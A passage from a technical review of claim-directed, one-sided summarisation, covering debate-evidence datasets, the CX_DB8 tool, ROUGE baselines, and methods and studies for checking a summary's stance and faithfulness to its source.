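| BERT-Large | 56.32 | 35.20 | 49.98 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 52.07 | 34.20 | 53.23 |
| Longformer | 60.21 | 38.53 | 57.21 |

Roush and Balaji think Longformer did best because it is a transformer designed for long inputs. The average source text exceeds BERT's 512-token limit, so BERT would miss any underlining near the end of a long card. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has to classify each word without the words that follow.

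GPT-2's ROUGE-L score is higher than its ROUGE-1 score, which should not normally happen because two texts can't share more words in the same order than they share in any order. The table may contain a misprint, or the scoring program may have calculated the two measures differently.

### Copying the whole text

Roush and Balaji don't compare the models with a simple baseline, such as underlining everything. That baseline would include every word the debater underlined, so its recall would be 1. Its precision would be the compression ratio c, the share of the source text that the debater underlined. The F1 score is then

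$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times c \times 1}{c + 1} = \frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

Roush and Balaji report a mean of 0.46 for c, the share of a card that debaters underline, but dividing the average underlined length (198) by the average card length (520) gives 0.38. The second figure gives long cards more weight, so debaters apparently underline a larger share of short cards.

| Compression ratio | Approximate F1 for copying everything |
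|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.46 | 0.63 |

On the scale of the earlier table, copying everything would score roughly 55 to 63 on ROUGE-1. It would score the same on ROUGE-L, because the underlined words keep their order in the source. GPT-2 scores below this range on both measures. BERT is near the bottom of the range on ROUGE-1 and below it on ROUGE-L, while Longformer is within the range on both. The published scores therefore don't show that any of the models learned to select words well enough to beat copying everything.

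This calculation is rough. If the ratio varies a lot between cards, the true baseline is lower than the one calculated from the average ratio. For example, if debaters underlined 20% of the text in half the cards and 72% in the other half, the mean ratio would still be 0.46, but the average F1 would be 0.59 instead of 0.63. Any length limit in the scoring program would also change the result. At the same F1, a model's extract may be more useful than the full text because it is shorter. Running the baseline on the test cards would give the actual score and needs no training.

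### Underlining without a claim

The networks receive the source text but not the claim, so they would underline the same words in the two sentences on buses whether a debater wanted to show that free buses attract passengers or that traffic barely fell. Roush and Balaji acknowledge that their models are "not queryable".

If the training cards include the same text cut for different claims, a network that isn't given the claim learns an average. If 70% of the cards with this text underline the first sentence and 30% underline the second, the best prediction is a probability of 0.7 for words in the first sentence and 0.3 for words in the second. A program that keeps words above 0.5 would always choose the first sentence, even for the debaters who wanted the second.

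Such a model may still work well on an article that argues for one side throughout, because most debaters would use the article for the same purpose. The model could also learn general patterns, such as underlining conclusions and skipping background.

Roush and Balaji suggest using the claim as a query, which would change the prediction to

$$p_i = P(u_i = 1 \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

where c now stands for the claim. PreQFAS shows one way to do this, by joining the query to the document before the network reads them. But the network could learn to ignore the claim if every source text came with only one, as models can on Debatepedia. Training it to switch sides requires texts that debaters have cut for opposing claims.

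### CX_DB8: scoring words against a claim

Debaters already had a tool that accepts a claim. Roush (2020), in *CX DB8*, describes a program that underlines a text without any training on cards. It uses ready-made word vectors and scores each word of the source in four steps:

1. Average the vectors of the words in the claim.
2. Take a window of neighbouring words around the source word and average their vectors.
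3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, and use it as the word's score.
4. Underline the highest-scoring words, up to a percentage that the user chooses.

Scoring a window instead of a single word lets the context influence the result. Wider windows produce longer runs of underlined words, because neighbouring words then share most of their window and so get similar scores. A user who wants a generic summary can enter "-1", which makes the program use the whole document as the query.

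The scores measure similarity in subject much better than agreement. Roush admits that "I love ice cream" and "I hate ice cream" look almost the same to the program, so a search for the harms of ice cream may return its benefits. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose all the word vectors have length 1 and the vectors for different words are at right angles, except that "love" and "hate" have a similarity of 0.6. The two sentences share three of their four words, so their similarity is

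$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6}{4} = 0.9$$

Word-level selection also makes it easier to misrepresent a source. Roush notes that the program can piece together a meaning the source's author never intended. Neither the window nor the similarity score prevents it from skipping a "not" or a condition.

Hellisotherpeople's *CX_DB8*, on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a rewritten version that uses sentence-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole stretch of text. It scores whole sentences by default, but users can still choose single words, phrases or paragraphs. In word mode, the window covers ten words on each side. Phrase mode also fills gaps of up to three words to make the extract more grammatical.

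By default, the new version underlines the top 30% of the text and highlights the top 15%. These cut-offs are relative, so the program underlines something even if nothing in the source supports the claim. Newer vectors still have the problem with sides, as Sparacino and colleagues found with their retriever before they trained it on opposing arguments.

Roush and Balaji report that CX_DB8 gets lower ROUGE scores than their trained models, but don't give the figures. The comparison would favour the trained models anyway, since they learned from debaters' underlining. Some debaters feared that CX_DB8's automatic underlining would encourage competitors to use sources they hadn't properly read.

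### OpenDebateEvidence

During the season, many teams post the evidence they have read to a website called OpenCaseList, so opponents can prepare. Roush, Shabazz and colleagues used these files to build OpenDebateEvidence. It has 4.83 million rows, and 3.51 million of them include a full source text. About two-thirds of the evidence comes from policy debate, and most of the rest from Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format with more emphasis on ethics.

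The collection stores the underlined and highlighted words separately. It also records the part of the debate each card belongs to, the side of the team that used it, and its number of near-copies, which is 122 for the card on biodiversity. Roush and colleagues suggest using the number of near-copies as a rough guide to quality, because debaters reuse good evidence.

The main experiments don't use the underlining. Language models received the full text and wrote a short summary in the form of a debater's claim, which was then compared with the real claim. The input didn't indicate which side the debater was arguing. When a text supported both sides, a model could write a good claim for the opposite side and receive a low ROUGE score.

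The fine-tuning method that worked best was LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each large matrix of parameters W unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the setting Roush and colleagues used, A and B would together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Roush and colleagues also tried orthogonalisation, which hardly changed the scores. This method removes one direction from the model's weight matrices, much as Nema and colleagues' D1 removes one from a context vector.

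The table gives results for the new collection. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the summaries out of 10.

| Model | Fine-tuning | ROUGE-1 | General quality | Support for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 30.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 25.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | LoRA | 25.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | LoRA, one million examples | 32.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
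| LLaMA3-70B | None | 33.8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | LoRA | 37.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Google Gemini | None | 32.5 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic Claude | None | 31.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

These ROUGE scores are not comparable with DebateSum's 52 to 60, which measured how well a model reproduced some 200 words copied from the source. A short claim written in new words is much harder to match exactly. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA3-70B's score by 3.4 points, so the model probably learned something about how debaters phrase claims. Claude scored 6 points lower than the fine-tuned model on ROUGE-1 but received the highest rating for general quality.

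The last column gives GPT-4o's ratings of how well each summary supported the document's own argument, rather than a claim chosen by the user. GPT-4o saw only the document and the summary. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of expert debaters, with a correlation of 0.74 for support.

Some other results in the paper need checking. It reports that further training on debate evidence improved Mistral-7B's scores on ArgAnalysis35K, a collection for judging the quality of arguments. But the scores it gives for Mistral-7B before that training are identical, including the error margins, to those it gives for BillSum, a collection of American legislation. At least one set was probably copied by mistake.

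In late May 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face removed the collection because its metadata identified individual students. The original release had shortened debaters' names, but the file names contained their full surnames and schools. A new version appeared at the end of July without 26 of the 45 columns. It keeps the claims, source texts, underlining and sides, so researchers can still use it to study one-sided summaries.

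### Looking for the same text under opposing claims

OpenDebateEvidence very probably contains texts that debaters have cut for opposing claims, since thousands of students on both sides of each resolution search the same literature. Roush and colleagues do not report how many such texts there are, and they did not use pairs of opposing cuts in their experiments.

The side column alone can't identify the pairs. Opposing teams might use the biodiversity card with the same claim, the affirmative to argue that its plan would save species and the negative to argue that the plan would destroy them. The label also may not match the speech. Roush and colleagues' example row marks the biodiversity card as affirmative, although it comes from the first negative speech.

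The same problem affects their test of stance detection, in which LLaMA3-8B learned to predict the label in this column. It reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with about 56% for always answering "negative". That is a good result for recognising which team used a card, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify whether a passage supports a given claim.

Researchers would have to compare the claims themselves. They could group the cards that share source sentences, as Roush and colleagues did to count near-copies, then look for contradictory claims within each group. This would take some care, because debaters' claims are often narrow. *MODS* gives the example "Colonialism made an exclusion hierarchy" and notes that such claims are hard to group under broad yes/no questions.

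With enough pairs, a direct test would be simple. Let U_a and U_b be the words that debaters underlined in one text for the opposing claims a and b. Let M_a and M_b be the words a model underlines in the same text when given each claim. If F is the F1 overlap between two sets of words, the test score is

$$T = \big[F(M_a, U_a) - F(M_a, U_b)\big] + \big[F(M_b, U_b) - F(M_b, U_a)\big]$$

A model that ignores the claim, for example by copying the whole text, underlines the same words both times, so M_a equals M_b and T is 0. If the debaters' two extracts share no words and the model reproduces both perfectly, T is 2. Comparing cards that different debaters cut from one text for the same claim would show how much people's underlining normally varies.

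*ORCHID*, the collection of Chinese debates, uses each side's own closing remarks as its one-sided summaries. These are long, at 43% and 41% of the length of the debate. Unlike a news article or report, the collection labels each utterance by side, so a summariser with access to those labels could copy from that side's speakers.

### Language models that use debaters' cards

In *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) took the source texts of 30 cards by college students and asked a version of GPT-4 to cut new cards from them. They gave the model the resolution, the text and target lengths based on averages, and asked it to write a claim and choose the words to underline and read aloud.

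| Average length in words | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 15.7 | 70.7 |
| Underlined words | 138.4 | 70.7 |
| Words read aloud | 67.4 | 24.3 |

The students' cards scored significantly higher for logical reasoning. Cause-and-effect reasoning appeared in 97% of them, compared with 37% of GPT-4's, while GPT-4's cards contained more plain facts. The difference in length may explain part of this, because 24 words leave little room for both a cause and its effect. GPT-4's averages for claims and underlined words are identical, which could be a reporting error. The study is small, uses a model that is no longer current, and did not test the model on cutting one text for two opposing claims.

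DeepDebater, a system that conducts whole policy debates, avoids most of the underlining problem by searching for cards that debaters have already made. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of language-model agents that search OpenDebateEvidence by keyword, select evidence and criticise each other's choices. The agents may go through hundreds of cards for one argument.

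Five experienced coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three by human debaters, without knowing which were which. The system's average scores were higher both for how accurately the claims summarised their cards (4.81 out of 5 against 4.05) and for overall quality (4.32 against 3.65). Six arguments is a very small sample, but the result suggests that language models can write claims that fit the evidence. That task is easier than finding support for a claim that someone else has chosen, because a model can adjust its claim to match the card.

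DeepDebater also won 17 of 20 simulated debates, with Google's Gemini as the judge. However, people had written its opponents' opening speeches beforehand, so it was not tested against debaters who could respond.

In 2026 Roush, Shabazz and colleagues released a version of OpenDebateEvidence in which a language model has labelled 85,600 cards with 25 properties. These include the strength of the reasoning connecting the evidence to the claim, and which side the card helps. The labels could help researchers find opposing cuts, but expert debaters have not checked them on a large scale.

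### From selected evidence to a written argument

A speech has to combine several points, each of which a card would support separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Which Side Are You On?*, built a dataset that covers the steps from choosing evidence to writing and judging an argument. The dataset uses 31 debate topics and takes its claims from Bar-Haim and colleagues' key points. Annotators collected 1,881 short texts that might support the claims, from forums, news sites and existing datasets.

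Annotators judged separately whether each text was relevant to a claim and whether it supported that claim. A one-sided summary needs text that meets both conditions. Annotators judged 2,002 texts relevant to a claim, and 1,456 of those supported it. Selecting by relevance alone would therefore have included 546 texts (27%) that did not support the claim.

The best model at this step was Flan-T5, which Google researchers had fine-tuned on many kinds of instructions. It was 84% accurate, but always answering "yes" would have been nearly as accurate. The model recognised 96% of the supporting texts and only 35% of the others, and these accuracies imply that about 81% of the test items were supporting. For a debater, the important weakness is that the model accepted about two-thirds of the texts that did not support the claim.

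Next, annotators compared 6,034 pairs of texts and chose the one they would rather use in a conversation. Two annotators agreed on only about 55% of the comparisons, so there may often be no single best piece of evidence to learn from. Six language models then used the claims and their evidence to write a script for each side of each topic. Annotators rated GPT-4's scripts highest on all eight qualities they scored, including helpfulness and faithfulness.

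The input to the writing step contains only claims and evidence for the requested side, so this step doesn't test whether a model can choose a side. Errors in selecting evidence still affect the result. A smaller version of Flan-T5 had an average ROUGE-L score of 39.6 when it worked from evidence that annotators had approved, but 24.5 when it worked from evidence that earlier models in the chain had selected. These scores measure similarity to GPT-4's scripts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the output supported the wrong side.

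## Measuring which side a summary takes and whether it is true to its source

A summary can repeat almost every word of the reference and still argue for the opposite side. One Debatepedia reference quoted by Nema and colleagues is "marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and alcohol". Deleting "no" keeps eight of the nine words, but the sentence now argues against marijuana. The table compares this altered sentence with the output of D1, one of Nema and colleagues' models, and with an invented paraphrase that keeps the reference's meaning. The scores count exact word matches, without stemming.

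| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marijuana is more harmful than tobacco and alcohol | 8/9 | 8/8 | 0.94 | 6/8 | 6/7 | 0.80 |
| marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and tobacco | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0.89 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| alcohol and tobacco do at least as much harm as cannabis | 3/9 | 3/11 | 0.30 | 0/8 | 0/10 | 0 |

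The reversed sentence has the highest ROUGE-1 F1 of the three, and the accurate paraphrase has the lowest. ROUGE-2 drops further because deleting "no" removes the pairs "is no" and "no more" and creates the pair "is more". But deleting "harmful" would lower the score by the same amount.

### Scores based on word vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing word vectors instead of exact words, so that synonyms can match. Each word of the reference is paired with the most similar word of the summary. If r_i is the vector of the i-th of m reference words and y_j that of a summary word, recall is

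$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \; \cos(r_i, y_j)$$

This helps with the paraphrase about cannabis but does little to catch the missing "no". Eight of the nine reference words still have exact counterparts, and "no" gets partial credit from the closest remaining word. The vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence, so deleting "no" could change all of them, but in practice the change seems to be small.

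*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews four studies that tested such scores on negated sentences. All four found that BERT-based scores stayed too high. The same problem affects BLEURT, which uses a BERT network trained on human ratings. In one example, a recent version of BLEURT gave the negated reference a score of 0.67.

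Anschütz and colleagues trained a small BLEURT model on pairs of sentences, half of them negated and half paraphrased. On a test of altered translations, its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard model, but its sensitivity to shuffled words was 0.05, compared with 0.46. Metrics can also miss changed numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports an edit that changed "seven" coworkers to "eight" and slightly raised the BERTScore, though the researchers were searching for edits that the score would miss.

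### Four checks

Any score based on a reference also needs a separate reference for each side, which DUC and Debatepedia don't have. An evaluator can instead compare each statement in the summary with the claim and the source. For the passage on free buses and the claim "Cities should make their buses free", four faulty statements each need a different check:

| Statement in the summary | Check that rejects it | Reason |
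|---|---|---|
| Free travel costs the city its fare income. | Side | It is accurate but counts against the claim. |
| Free buses take large numbers of cars off the road. | Support in the source | The passage says that car traffic barely fell. |
| Some bus passengers used to walk or cycle. | Relevance | It is accurate but gives no reason to make buses free. |
| Free buses are probably worth trying. | Qualifiers | The author recommends this only where fares bring in little money. |

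### Side and relevance

To check which side a summary takes, a stance classifier reads the claim and a statement from the summary, then labels the statement as for, against or neutral. Researchers now often use a language model as the classifier. It should label each statement separately, because it could easily label a whole summary "for" when the summary contains three supporting points and one objection.

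Language models' judgements of stance agree fairly well with people's, but the level of agreement varies with the text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three language-model judges with three human annotators on 200 texts about ten topics. The average correlation was 0.79 between pairs of judges and 0.77 between pairs of annotators. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), language-model judges and people placed 100 texts on a seven-point scale from left to right. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.63, but the researchers had chosen the kind of text on which the judges disagreed most.

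Some of this disagreement comes from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies and found that language models agreed with people more when people agreed with each other. A disputed label may therefore mean the statement is ambiguous. But agreement among judges can also mislead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested questions language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, and have biases of their own.

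A label of "for" or "against" also doesn't show how strong a position is. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) treats intensity as a separate quality, since "praises" may express a stronger belief than "supports". A summary saying that the bus passage's author "demands" free buses gives the right side but overstates the author's support.

Evaluators need to ask about relevance separately, with a question such as "If this statement is true, does it give a reason to accept the claim?" In 2023, Laskar and colleagues used language models to find irrelevant queries in Debatepedia. The models were often wrong, even though their task was easier, because a query only had to concern the same subject as the summary. An evaluator could test a newer model's judgments by including accurate statements that are on the right subject but have no bearing on the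 claim.

### Support in the source

A source entails a statement if someone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. The usual method splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims and checks each against the source. If f(s_i, d) is 1 when document d supports statement s_i and 0 when it doesn't, there are two ways to combine the results for n statements:

$$F_{\text{strict}} = \min_i f(s_i, d) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i, d)$$

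A summary with one false sentence out of three scores 0 on the strict rule and 0.67 on the average. Most collections of human judgements are supposed to follow the strict rule, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence in four such collections and found that people often accept a summary that is mostly right. The average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

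All five models found the same fault in between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. A manual review of 78 flagged sentences confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A judge that agrees closely with human labels for whole summaries may therefore miss single errors, including the kind a debater most needs to find, a sentence that reverses the source's meaning.

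Checking every sentence lets mistakes accumulate. The best of the five models disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst on up to 29%. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of accurate sentences, and its mistakes are independent, an entirely accurate five-sentence summary passes the strict rule only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Larger models have similar error rates on a harder task. *DocScope* (2026), a test of reasoning about long documents, reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with human labels on about 91% of judgements of factual consistency. Their kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.77 and 0.79. A model's judgements can also vary from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the older Llama 3.1 scored an average of 59.1% in single runs and 61.4% with a majority vote over three runs. Guessing would give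 50%.

Ri and colleagues tested automatic scores on one-sided summaries. They built 370 summaries of political articles, some with planted points that came from the other side or reversed the article's meaning. The table shows how well each score matched perspective faithfulness, the share of a summary's points that belong to the requested side. The last column shows how often the score ranked the better of two summaries of the same article first, which would be 0.50 by chance.

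| Score | Correlation | Better summary chosen |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| SummaC | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MiniCheck | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Language-model judge (Mistral-7B) | 0.71 | 0.54 |

SummaC, MiniCheck and AlignScore are trained models that estimate whether a source supports a text. MiniCheck and AlignScore did well. Recall, the measure used for DUC, was useless for this purpose. The language-model judge had the best correlation but was little better than chance at choosing between two summaries, probably because it rated them from 1 to 5 and many pairs would have tied.

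These results probably don't carry over to a source that contains arguments for both sides. Ri and colleagues' sorted articles contained no points from the other side, so a check for support could catch such a point in a summary. The bus passage contains the objection about lost fares, so AlignScore should accept that objection even in a summary meant to support the claim.

### Accurate statements that mislead

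A summary copied from its source can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying parts of news articles. One summary of an article about an expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", implying that they had died while cleaning. The article said they had died trying to climb the mountain.

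At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of the problems were broken references or connections between sentences, but 4.9% misled readers in other ways, for example by selecting only part of the story. Two systems that chose text to maximise their ROUGE score had the most problems. Automatic measures were poor at detecting the misleading selections. FactCC tests whether the source supports each sentence, and a sentence copied whole will nearly always pass. Its correlation with the "misleading" label was about zero. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the existing measures, at 0.11.

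Journalists can mislead with quotations in the same way. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies headline quotes that take a speaker's words out of context and change their meaning.

A one-sided summary is supposed to omit objections, so an omission check has to distinguish separate objections from facts that change the meaning or force of a statement in the summary. Whether an omission is acceptable depends on the claim the summary supports. Suppose a summary says that passenger numbers rose by a third when buses became free, but omits that most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle. The omission is acceptable if the claim is "Free buses attract new passengers", but misleading if the claim is "Free buses take cars off the road", because readers would assume that the new passengers used to drive.

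One method is to compare what a reader would conclude with and without the full text. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for news previews, each a headline and a picture. A language model wrote one interpretation of the preview and then another of the whole article, and marked the preview as misleading if the two differed substantially. The collection has 6,000 previews on which two models agreed, half of them marked as misleading. Human annotators confirmed over 94% of the labels they checked.

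Other models often missed the omissions, even when given the article. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, classified each kind of preview correctly.

| Model | Misleading previews | Other previews |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42% | 95% |
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 71% | 68% |
| 235 billion parameters | 76% | 96% |

Reasoning helped the small model find omissions, but also led it to raise many more false alarms. Li and colleagues excluded previews on which their two labelling models disagreed, so harder cases would probably lower all these figures. A judge without the full evidence is at a further disadvantage. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models could often tell how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when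 the message left something out.

A second method looks for evidence that limits each statement. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, developed SmoothScore for reports that language models write from many sources:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions.
2. Have one agent search the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion.
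3. Have another agent search them for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
4. Group the evidence by subject, and have a judge score the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5.

In one example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images was more promising than another. The first agent found that people preferred pictures made by Emu3, a model that uses the favoured approach. The second agent found a benchmark in the same paper on which Emu3 did worse than its rival. Across four collections of questions, about a quarter of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, which means a material overstatement. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

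SmoothScore also penalises summaries for omitting contrary evidence, so it would have to be adapted for one-sided summaries. The judge would have to ignore independent objections and count only evidence that limits a statement in the summary.

A third method compares the wording of the source and the summary, as Peters and Chin-Yee did to find summaries that broadened the source's conclusions. Changes of wording are easier to label consistently than misleading omissions, but this method would miss the dropped condition about fares, because "Free buses are probably worth trying" is a general recommendation in the present tense with or without the condition.

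Whichever method an evaluator uses, checking should be a separate step from writing. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 unanswered research questions. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building the answers from that judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised the 8% to 95%. A model may therefore be able to catch overstatements in a summary even if it would have made them itself when writing.

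### One document, two opposed claims

These checks can approve a summary even if the system ignored the claim, because a source that mostly favours one side will tend to produce a summary for that side anyway. A direct test is to give the system the same document twice, once with a claim a and once with the opposite claim b. For each summary y, let n₊ be the number of statements that support a and n₋ the number that oppose it. The side score S and the steering score G are then

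$$S(y) = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-} \qquad\qquad G = S(y_a) - S(y_b)$$

G is 2 if the summary switches sides completely, 0 if its balance doesn't change, and negative if it moves the wrong way. Like the underlining test for debate cards, G compares two outputs for one text, but it doesn't need reference extracts. The scores below are for five imaginary systems summarising the bus passage.

| System | Points for and against free buses, when asked to support them | Points for and against, when asked to oppose them | G | Words the two summaries share | Statements without support in the source |
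|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 40% | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 2 | 20% | 0 of 6 |
| 5 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 2 | 20% | 2 of 6 |

System 1 ignores the claim. System 2 changes the wording of its summary but not the side it takes, so a test that measured only the difference between the summaries would wrongly score it well. System 3 can support free buses but gives a balanced summary when asked to oppose them. Systems 4 and 5 take the requested side equally well, but System 5 includes some support that isn't in the source.

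Each request needs several runs, since random sampling can produce different summaries for the same claim. The test should also include documents that support only one side. When asked to support the other side, the model should report that the source offers no support, and a high G would suggest that it invented some.

It may help to show the judge both summaries at once, without saying which request produced which. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model agreed more with human annotators when it read a court's opinion and the dissent together than when it read them separately. The annotators had also read them together, which may explain some of the improvement.

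*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news system that writes "agree" and "disagree" summaries, and notes that no established benchmark tests whether such summaries keep to their side. The closest published experiment is in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025), where OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 Swiss court decisions for different legal roles. The opposing roles were the plaintiff's and respondent's lawyers in private-law cases, and the defence lawyer and prosecutor in criminal cases. But the prompt told the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires.

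Two other language models listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one party, and checked which ones each summary included. The favourability score is the share of favourable points included minus the share of unfavourable ones. Subtracting the score of the opposing role's summary gives a gap that, like G, can range from −2 to 2:

| Judge | Criminal, facts | Criminal, reasoning | Private, facts | Private, reasoning |
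|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Seven of the eight gaps are in the expected direction, but all are tiny, and most are smaller than the variation between versions of the evaluation. On criminal facts, summaries written without any role were slightly more favourable to the defence than the defence lawyer's summaries.

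Three people with Swiss legal training saw much clearer differences in a sample of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Their agreement was moderate for criminal cases (kappa 0.47) and weaker for private law (0.28).

The prompts may explain why people saw a difference that the automatic score largely missed, because they told the defence and private-law lawyers to anticipate and refute the other side's arguments. Mentioning an unfavourable fact to rebut it helps the client, but the automatic score counts the fact as unfavourable content. A stance check for such summaries would have to record whether the summary accepts or rebuts each point.

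## Large language models asked for one side or for both

A language model that follows instructions doesn't need a collection of claims, documents and one-sided summaries to learn from. The user can state the side in the prompt, for example: "Summarise what this article offers in support of the claim that cities should make their buses free. Leave out the objections, but keep any condition the author attaches to a point." Debatepedia's triples had no place for such an instruction. If c is the claim, r the side ("for" or "against") and d the document, the task becomes

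$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid c, r, d)$$

Changing one word of the prompt now changes r but not c or d. The model's output may still not reflect the change, or may reflect it better for one side than for the other.

### Steering political summaries

In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown tested language models on material from The Flip Side, a website that collects opinion passages on American political disputes and summarises the left's and the right's views separately. Their dataset, PoliSum, covers 907 issues with about ten passages each, roughly half from each side. The eleven models received the passages in one mixed list, without labels, and had to summarise each side's view.

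The stronger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, took significantly more of their wording from the requested side's passages. T5, Flan-T5 and the small Mistral model drew about equally on both sides. BART, a news summariser that doesn't follow instructions, drew more on right-leaning passages whichever side it had to summarise.

Political science students rated how accurately a sample of summaries conveyed the stance of the source passages. GPT-4o averaged 3.2, the human-written references 2.9 and Mistral 2.4. GPT-4o's lead over the references was larger for reasoning (2.9 against 1.8), but its summaries were twice as long, which left more room for explanation. A request for "the left's view" also relies on the model's knowledge of American politics, whereas a debater's claim states the position directly.

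Every model also drew most heavily on the first passage, so Deas and McKeown alternated the two sides and averaged the results over both starting orders. A user who pastes in five articles for a policy and then five against it gets no such correction for order.

Automatic scores are a poor way to check whether a model summarises both sides equally well. GPT-4o's right-leaning summaries averaged 51.8 on AlignScore, which measures how well the source text supports a summary, while its left-leaning ones averaged 41.0. In one pair of summaries from another model, the left-leaning one scored 0.8 and the right-leaning one 94.4, although Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable error in either. They suspect that the scoring models have political biases.

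Ri and colleagues looked for ways to improve one-sided summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. Elaborate prompting helped only slightly, whether three copies of the model revised their summaries after reading each other's or the model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own. Reranking worked better. The model wrote nine summaries, a second model scored them for coverage and perspective faithfulness, and the program kept the best.

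A simple calculation shows why this can help. If each attempt has a 30% chance of keeping to the requested side, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of nine succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^9 = 0.96$$

The scorer still has to identify the good summary. Ri and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on pairs of its own summaries, raising the probability of the higher-scoring summary in each pair relative to the other. This improved the results further, especially perspective faithfulness, and required no human-written examples.

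Some debating systems also summarise evidence for a position. *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) describes an entry to Touché 2025, a shared evaluation of systems that work with arguments. A search program retrieved ten arguments, and a language model used them to write a reply of at most 60 words opposing the user. The organisers counted how many replies met each of the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which include relation (be relevant) and quality (say only what you have evidence for).

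GPT-4.1 met the maxim of relation in 82% of its replies but the maxim of quality in only 17%. The organisers' baseline scored 32% and 100% respectively. None of the six models exceeded 31% on quality, although the prompt required them to rely strictly on the retrieved evidence. A system that only repeated retrieved arguments would do well on quality, which may explain the baseline's perfect score. The prompt also forbade citations, so a reader couldn't trace a doubtful statement to its source.

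### Equal help for both sides

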